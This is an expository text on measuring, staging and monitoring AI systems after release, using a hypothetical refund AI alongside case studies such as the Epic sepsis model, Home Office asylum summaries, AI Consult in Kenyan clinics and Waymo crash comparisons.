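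*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that fail are incomplete. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for each stage of the release. For the quiet launch in March, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports only "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot.

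It's hard to know what caused the improvement, because the Government Digital Service (GDS) made several changes between the stages. It replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, changed how the system searched for guidance and extended it from business questions to all topics. GDS tested each change against set measures, and its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a rule much like Lonkar's, that each revision had to improve at least one of six qualities without harming the others. But GDS doesn't report assigning users at random to the old and new versions, so we can't tell from its figures whether the improvement came from better software or easier questions.

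GOV.UK Chat only answers questions, and each answer links to the official guidance so that users can check it. GDS is now experimenting with agents that carry out tasks for people. The 90% figure doesn't measure how often such an agent would submit the wrong form.

### Expanding what the system may do

An organisation can also expand a system by giving it more permissions, and Lonkar's framework limits the canary release by permissions as well as by traffic. The refund AI could go through four levels:

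| Permission | What the AI does | What the retailer learns | What it still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Looks up the order and recommends a decision | Whether it finds the right records and applies the policy | Whether it can carry out the decision correctly |
| Draft for approval | Prepares the payment and email for a person to approve | Which drafts staff change, and why | What happens when nobody checks |
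| Act within limits | Pays refunds under $50 itself, up to a daily total | How often small refunds go wrong, and how customers respond | Whether it handles large refunds as well |
| Act alone | Decides and pays every refund | How often it fails across all requests | Which failures are too rare to have appeared |

Results from the approval stage can make the AI look much safer than it is. Suppose it gets 2% of its drafts wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes. Customers then experience a failure rate of 0.4%. If the manager relies on that figure and removes the reviewers, the failure rate rises to 2%. The retailer therefore has to measure mistakes in the drafts before anyone corrects them.

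Even the failure rate measured on drafts may change once the AI acts alone. When a reviewer corrects a wrong order number early on, the AI uses the right one in the remaining steps. Without that correction, it may refund the wrong order and then email the wrong customer. Some people may also send more false claims once they learn that nobody checks. And an AI working alone overnight could repeat a mistake hundreds of times, when a reviewer could have noticed and stopped it after three.

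The retailer should therefore treat each new permission as a new release. It could let the AI pay refunds under $50 without approval for 1% of customers, keep requiring approval for everyone else, and audit both groups. Good results would justify letting the AI do this for more customers, but the retailer would have to test larger refunds separately.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, removed a check of this kind when it expanded an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews. In the pilot, specialists reviewed every summary before anyone used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. From April 2026 the tool was available to all asylum caseworkers, and the specialists checked only a sample. By July, 45 of the 203 summaries they had assessed (22%) had failed, according to the Electronic Immigration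 Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. A second review of 56 summaries failed 30, about 15% of the original 203.

Open Rights Group, the campaign group that obtained these figures, concludes in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. That may be true, but the pilot and the later checks used different standards. Illingworth (2026) explains in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that a summary failed the later checks if it was no use for getting to know the case or scored badly for consistency. Leaving out the most important facts lowered its relevance score but couldn't make it fail. The later standard may therefore be more lenient about omissions and stricter about usefulness.

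The Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. If they picked the 203 at random, the sample is large enough to estimate the initial failure rate at between about 17% and 28%. The more serious problem is that the other 99.7% reached caseworkers without the check that had protected the pilot. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document, but the tool saved time in the pilot because people spent 32% less time reviewing transcripts. Caseworkers can report bad summaries by email, and they sent seven reports in four months. If the tool produced about 70,000 summaries in that time, as the campaigners estimate, and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers could have reported about 10,000.

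## Monitoring after full release

Once every customer has the new version, the retailer no longer has a group on the old one to compare it with. If the failure rate rises, staff have to notice it by comparing this week's cases with earlier weeks'. Suppose the refund AI has settled at 2%. Several kinds of change could move it:

| What changes | Refund-desk case | Where it may show first |
| --- | --- | --- |
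| The mix of cases | In January, gift returns raise the share of awkward requests from 10% to 25% | The weekly count of gift requests |
| The right answer | The retailer cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, but the AI's instructions still say 30 | An audit that applies the new policy |
| Users' behaviour | Customers learn that "arrived broken" gets a refund without a photo | More damage claims, but no more damaged goods at the warehouse |
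| Connected software | The order database starts putting the month first, so the AI reads 3 April as 4 March | A jump in refusals for late requests |
| The model | The supplier puts a new model behind the same product name, and it stops accepting gift receipts | Different decisions on a fixed set of old requests |

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in the right answer for a given case. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that every medical prediction model has an implicit expiry date because patients, treatments and measurement methods change.

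An AI's failure rate can rise because it gets more awkward requests, even if it handles each kind as well as before. In the earlier example, it failed on 1% of ordinary requests and 11% of awkward ones. If awkward requests rise to a quarter of the total, its overall failure rate goes from 2% to 3.5%. To check for this, the retailer can apply the current failure rate for each kind of request to the old mix. If the result is still 2%, the change in mix explains the rise. Customers still get more wrong decisions, so the manager may want to send gift returns to staff in January, provided staff handle them better.

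Supplier updates are harder to anticipate. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they struggle to adapt to vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they go live. The retailer can ask for notice of changes and, where the supplier allows it, stay on a fixed version. It can also run the same 200 old requests every night. The AI's decisions vary between runs, so staff first need to learn how many normally change. If two decisions usually change and one night 15 do, something is different. The test should go through the whole system, with payments switched off, to catch changes like those in Claude Code too.

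### Setting a weekly limit

Old requests can't reveal new kinds of failure, so the retailer also needs a regular audit of live ones:

1. Staff estimate the normal failure rate from several thousand audited cases. Here it is 2%.
2. Each week staff audit 400 random requests against the current policy.
3. Staff plot the number of failures against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed.
4. If the count reaches the limit, a named person investigates.

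At five minutes a case, the checks take about 33 hours a week, or most of one full-time job.

The audit should find 400 × 0.02 = 8 failures in a normal week. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8. A three-sigma limit is three standard deviations above the norm, or 16.4, so 17 failures trigger an alert. If the failure rate hasn't changed, 17 or more failures will occur by chance in about one week in 300, or one false alarm in nearly six years.

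This kind of graph, a Shewhart control chart, works well for large faults. If the failure rate jumps to 6%, the chart has about a 95% chance of raising an alert in the first week. But if the rate rises only to 3%, the audit finds 12 failures in an average week and reaches the 17 needed for an alert in only about one week in ten. The alert takes ten weeks on average, and by then the AI has made nearly 1,200 more wrong decisions than it would have at 2%.

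Setting the limit also requires a good estimate of the normal rate. If the true rate had been a steady 2.5%, a limit of 17 would cause a false alarm about every nine months.

### Adding up small rises

The Shewhart chart judges each week separately, so five mildly bad weeks in a row count for nothing. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, gives the rule:

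new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's failures − *k*)

The reference value *k* lies between the count expected at the normal rate and the count expected at the rate the retailer wants to detect. For *m* cases a week and a rise from p₀ to p₁, it is:

k = −m × ln( (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) ) ÷ ln( p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)) )

With 400 cases and a rise from 2% to 3%, *k* is 9.87, which the retailer can round to 10. In normal weeks the audit finds about 8 failures, so the total tends to fall and stays near zero. At a 3% failure rate, the total climbs by about two a week.

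Suppose the retailer sets the alert at a total of 10. The failure rate rises to 3%, and the next six audits find 12, 9, 14, 13, 11 and 12 failures. The total goes 2, 1, 5, 8, 9, 11, which triggers the alert in week six, although no single week had close to 17 failures. The rise probably began just after the total was last at zero, so staff can look for the cause by checking the log for changes around then.

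Apart from the rounding, this is the sequential test from the staged rollout with a reset. Taking the logarithm of that test's score turns its multiplications into additions, and the reset stops a long good spell from hiding a later fault. The price is that a chart that runs for ever will eventually give a false alarm, so the retailer has to choose how often it will accept one:

| Alert rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 3% |
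| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 failures in one week | Nearly 6 years | 10 weeks |
| Running total of 10 | 7 years | 5.6 weeks |
| Running total of 6 | 13 months | 3.5 weeks |

A threshold of 10 for the total does better than the weekly limit on both counts. Lowering it to 6 saves about two more weeks, which avoids about 240 wrong decisions, but adds roughly one needless investigation a year. That seems worthwhile if an investigation takes a day, but not if it means switching the AI off.

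The weekly limit detects sudden large faults slightly faster. In a comparison by JMP, which makes statistics software, it becomes the faster method at a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations, or seven extra failures a week here. Bourazas notes that many organisations run both charts.

Both calculations assume that each week's result is independent of the last. In one of Bourazas's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between successive results cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. Gift returns could make weekly results correlated throughout January, so the retailer should compare January's count with what it expects for January.

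When outcomes arrive late, any chart of them is delayed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Similarly, the refund desk could chart repeat contacts every day, but it would still need the audit because most failures in the earlier example led to no repeat contact.

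An alert is only a reason to investigate. Some of the practitioners Rao and colleagues heard from were unsure what to do when monitoring found an anomaly. At the refund desk, the investigator could first check whether a new auditor is applying the policy more strictly, then look at the version log, the mix of requests and the results for each customer group.

### Groups that the average hides

Suppose 5% of requests are in Spanish, and the AI gets 10% of those wrong and 1.6% of the rest. In a month with 50,000 requests, it would fail on 250 of the 2,500 Spanish requests and 760 of the other 47,500. That is 1,010 failures in total, so the dashboard would still show 2%. If an upgrade caused this by making the AI better in English and worse in Spanish, neither chart would show a change.

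A weekly sample of 400 would contain about 20 Spanish requests, two of them failures. The 95% range for the Spanish failure rate would be 3% to 30%, too wide to be much help. The retailer could instead sample 100 Spanish requests and 300 others. Ten failures in the 100 would give a range of 5.5% to 17%, clearly worse than the norm. To get the overall rate, staff weight each group's rate by its share of all requests. In this example, the overall estimate stays almost exactly as precise as before because the extra checks go to the group where failures are most common.

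Watching many groups creates false alarms, though. If 20 independent charts each give a false alarm about once every six years, together they give one about every 15 weeks. Picking out the worst-looking group is even more likely to mislead. If the AI failed on exactly 2% of requests in all 20 groups and staff checked 100 from each, there would be about a 65% chance of seeing a failure rate of 5% or more in at least one group.

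If the retailer raised every group's limit to compensate, it would find real problems later. It is usually better to treat a group's bad result as a lead and check a few hundred new cases from that group. The cases that raised the suspicion shouldn't count towards confirming it. The manager should also choose in advance which groups to watch every week, starting with those where a failure would do the most harm.

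### The Epic sepsis model

A supplier's average can hide differences between customers in the same way. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model had a 63% chance of ranking a stay with sepsis above one without, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians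 had not treated promptly with antibiotics, so clinicians would have had to consider about 38 flagged stays for each chance to treat someone sooner.

These results were much worse than Epic's own. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more cases. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes.

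Later studies found more problems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where patients were sicker. When researchers used only data from before a patient's tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model's inputs included antibiotics, so some of its warnings may have repeated what doctors already suspected.

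In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the first version across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The first version ran silently while the new one sent the alerts.

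| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of ranking a sepsis case above another case | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The figures also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model can't reliably score patients who develop sepsis within an hour and before a blood count is available. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

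### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even the second version's results may overstate how well it performed. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert can prompt those orders, so a patient may be counted as a sepsis case partly because of the alert, which is then scored as correct. The distortion is probably small here, because the recorded sepsis rate didn't change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

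The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose the retailer adds a model that predicts which refused customers will dispute the charge with their bank. It flags 1,000 people, 500 of whom would file a dispute if nobody contacted them. Staff phone all 1,000 and settle 300 of the 500 disputes before they start. Only 200 flagged customers then go to their bank, so the share of correct flags appears to fall from 50% to 20%. The model is as accurate as before, and if a manager switches it off, disputes like the 300 that staff settled will reach the bank again.

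Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect in medicine. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity came out about 40% too low and its share of correct alerts about 65% too low. In the retailer's case, the correction is simple if the number of prevented disputes is known:

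true share of correct flags = observed share + prevented disputes ÷ flags = 20% + 300/1,000 = 50%

But the retailer can't observe the disputes that its calls prevented. It could estimate their number by not phoning a random 10% of flagged customers and counting how many dispute the charge. A hospital may not be able to withhold alerts at random once they are part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the treatment's effect from patient records instead. Their corrected figures closely tracked the true ones in simulation, but the method needs data on everything that influences both who gets treated and how they fare, and no test can confirm that nothing is missing.

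A harmful model can look accurate for the same reason. If doctors withhold treatment from patients because a model predicts they will do badly, the lack of treatment may make the prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can still rank patients accurately after release while its use harms them, and that a fall in accuracy can be a sign of benefit. The paper raises that second possibility for findings like the 2021 Michigan results, but the later coin-toss result makes it less likely that successful treatment explains most of the Epic model's weakness.

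The refund audit largely avoids this problem because the checker applies the policy to the file as it stood on the day. When the label is a later event, such as a death or a dispute, the organisation should track those events as well as the model's accuracy.

### What organisations find difficult

Rao and colleagues' report, NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), describes how far most organisations are from monitoring of this kind. The team built up its collection of papers from an initial 23 by following citations and participants' suggestions, and its workshops drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Reviewers then sorted excerpts from the papers and the discussions into six categories of monitoring:

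| Category | A question for the refund desk |
| --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the AI still apply the policy correctly? |
| Operational | Is the service available and fast enough? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand why the AI refused them? |
| Security | Can someone trick it into paying? |
| Compliance | Do its decisions follow consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does its use leave people better off overall? |

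The charts in this section cover only functionality. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. According to the report, this may be a sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

The most basic barrier to monitoring is the lack of agreed standards for what to measure and how, so two organisations may report figures that nobody can compare. Cost is another barrier, especially when people have to check the cases or the agent's tasks are long, and some participants said that organisations may skip monitoring because of it. Detailed logs also raise privacy concerns, because the records that let staff reconstruct a failure may identify the customer.

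A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they report back, and a deployer often can't see what an outside application does with its data. Companies have little incentive to publish their failures, and participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is, but it gives a fair idea of what a retailer would need to negotiate with its supplier before signing a contract.

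### Monitoring duties under EU law

The EU AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. A refund AI probably isn't high-risk. Providers (organisations that put a system on the market under their own name) must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. They must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident is widespread, according to Secure Privacy. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring the system and tell the provider about risks they find.

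The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, including the deployers' duties, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The providers' monitoring duties are in a different chapter, but they cover only high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

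## Comparing an AI system with what it replaces

A monitoring chart can show that the refund AI's failure rate has stayed at 2%, but not whether 2% is good. The AI halves the number of mistakes at this refund desk, where staff got 4% wrong, but it would double them at a retailer whose staff get only 1% wrong. To know whether the AI helps, the manager has to estimate how the same requests would have turned out without it, because nobody can observe that directly. Some ways of estimating it are much better than others.

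### Four kinds of comparison

The simplest comparison is between results before and after the change. The retailer compares the staff's failure rate in January with the AI's in February. But January has many gift returns, which can raise the failure rate. If staff got 5.5% wrong in January and would have got 4% wrong in February, the AI's 2% looks like an improvement of 3.5 points, but 1.5 of those points come from the change of month. Companies also tend to buy a new system after an unusually bad period, and results often recover afterward whatever the company does.

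Comparing people who use the AI with people who don't, in the same month, removes the effect of the season, but volunteers are rarely typical. Suppose the retailer offers its staff an AI assistant, and the more careful half take it up. They would get 3% of requests wrong without it, and the others get 5% wrong. An assistant that did nothing would then appear to prevent two mistakes in every hundred requests. The same bias arises when software sends the easy requests to the AI and the difficult ones to staff.

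A staggered introduction is usually better. One team gets the AI in March and another in June. Between February and April the first team's failure rate falls from 4.0% to 2.5%, while the second team's falls from 4.4% to 3.9% without the AI. The second team's fall shows roughly what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is:

(4.0 − 2.5) − (4.4 − 3.9) = 1.0 percentage point

Economists call this difference-in-differences. The teams can start at different rates, but the method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the AI. That assumption fails if the manager gave the AI first to a team of new recruits, who would have improved quickly anyway.

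Random assignment is the strongest design. If the retailer draws lots, the two groups are alike on average in every respect, including those nobody recorded. Chance differences remain, but the confidence interval allows for them. Random assignment doesn't stop staff with the AI from passing on what they learn to colleagues without it, which makes the AI look less useful than it is. It also doesn't correct any bias that arises when outcomes go missing more often in one group. If the retailer randomises staff instead of requests, it needs more cases because of the design effect.

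### The jobs that Commonwealth Bank cut and restored

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Staff said the opposite, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal for refusing to be open about call volumes.

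The bank reversed the decision in August. A spokesperson said in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the affected staff keep their jobs or choose other options.

That statement doesn't include an admission that the figure of 2,000 was wrong, and both sides could have been right. For example, if calls would have risen from 50,000 a week to 55,000 without the bot, and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, staff would have received 53,000. That is 2,000 fewer than without the bot, but 3,000 more than before it was introduced. The first difference measures the bot's effect, while the bank needs the second to work out how many staff it needs. The bank may also have counted callers who gave up on the bot and rang again. Neither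 side has published the weekly totals needed to settle the question.

The bank could have found out by sending a random share of callers straight to staff for a few weeks. It could then have compared how many minutes of staff time the two groups needed, including repeat calls.

### Customer service with an AI assistant

The best-known study of AI in customer service is *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. It examined an assistant that suggests replies to support agents while they chat with customers. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The 2023 version covered 5,179 agents, according to a literature review, *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023).

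In the journal version, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, in both speed and quality. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers' messages became more positive, and fewer agents quit. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the tool as a "knowledge equaliser" because it improved the performance of the weakest agents more than that of the best.

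A company can't assume that the 15% figure applies to its refund desk. The economists judged quality by whether problems were resolved and how customers rated the service, which are only proxy measures. They studied an assistant whose suggestions a person could ignore, so the study provides no failure rate for an AI that decides alone. It also wasn't designed to show effects on wages or the number of jobs.

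An average gain can also hide a loss in some groups. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which divided customer service agents into five groups. Using the AI cut response times by about 12% in one group. In another, it raised response times by about 9%, and the share of customers who had to come back rose by about 3.5 percentage points. If a second test confirms the pattern, a manager might do better to give the tool only to the staff it helps.

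### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with less training than a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while the clinician types up a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge the red pop-up but still makes every decision.

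Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested AI Consult on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

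Those are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. Someone who knew only that clinicians using AI made treatment errors in about half their visits would probably want to ban the tool, even though clinicians without it made more of them.

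The result depended on persuading clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, those with AI Consult left serious (red) alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, whose software recorded alerts without displaying them. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that responses were arriving too slowly, so Penda rewrote the code to return them in under three seconds on average. It also appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the control group.

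In the first month the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, and the interval included zero. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and a management campaign, so a clinic that only switched the software on would probably see a smaller benefit.

A more serious doubt is that the physicians judged visits by reading the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who asked the same questions as before but recorded more of the answers would have scored better. The physicians also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the grader instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% rather than 13%. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

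Patients' own reports were less clear. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the call.

### A second trial that followed the patients

The main outcome of a later trial at Penda was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with only about 1%. A panel of family physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the AI tool, decided which patients had experienced treatment failure. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms,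 needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

In the raw figures, the clinicians without AI did slightly better. But in the trial's main analysis, which allows for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no effect.

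The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If more patients fail treatment at some clinics whoever treats them, the raw comparison makes the group that works there most look worse. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

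The trial couldn't have detected a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, based on the sample-size formula for the staged rollout and the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

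As in the first study, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but neither study established that patients recovered more often. Better notes may not help patients much. A benefit may also have been hard to detect, because most patients in primary care recover anyway and 14 days may be too short to see the effect of a correct diagnosis. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some clinicians in its control group may also have learned from AI Consult during the first study, which had ended four days earlier. Clinicians in that study came to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared.

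The trial's finding doesn't rule out large benefits for a few patients. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Her story, like the viral refund, is weak evidence of the average effect, but a trial that counts treatment failures over 14 days could easily miss such a benefit.

### Waymo and human drivers

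Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Nobody assigns journeys at random to Waymo or to human drivers, so researchers compare crashes per mile in the same areas and try to adjust for the differences. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
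| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

These ranges are calculated from the numbers of crashes and treat the human rates as exact. The first range is wide because Waymo had only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction in crashes also varies by type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

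Waymo excludes motorways from the human figures. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, and taxis spend more time in busy areas, so Waymo also weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

The other adjustment is for crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo has to report any injury that someone alleges, but the US government estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse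 on those measures.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, approached the reporting problem from the other side. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 78% were too minor. They then compared the remaining Waymo crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, with human crashes in police records. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo crashed less often:

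| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Waymo hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

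Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes. The researchers included 39 crashes that they considered only "maybe" reportable, and without those the reduction would be about 88%. The cyclist figure is based on only three crashes, so it shows little either way. Waymo's own later data are more informative, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists where 65 were expected.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable.

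The benchmark may be another reason. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo wasn't operating. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use most. The human injury crash rate for San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's data. The correction for unreported crashes can explain only part of that gap. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing by miles isn't enough, because the result still depends on how researchers construct the benchmark and on where and in what conditions cars drive.

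### Objections to the Waymo figures

One objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. The company replies that its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, that its crash counts come from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The IIHS result greatly weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the IIHS researchers also had to get Waymo's mileage from the company.

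Critics also object to the benchmark. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a driverless car could crash less often than average and still be worse than a careful person. Streetsblog considers the human standard far too low. Waymo answers that it's measuring the effect of its cars on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues regard comparisons with average drivers and with careful ones as legitimate. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association makes the opposite complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the human record.

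Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that explains little of why they have fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. A study covering 25 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent models.

Empty cars matter more, because they have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty, and 81% of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. Its reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a modest part of the benefit.

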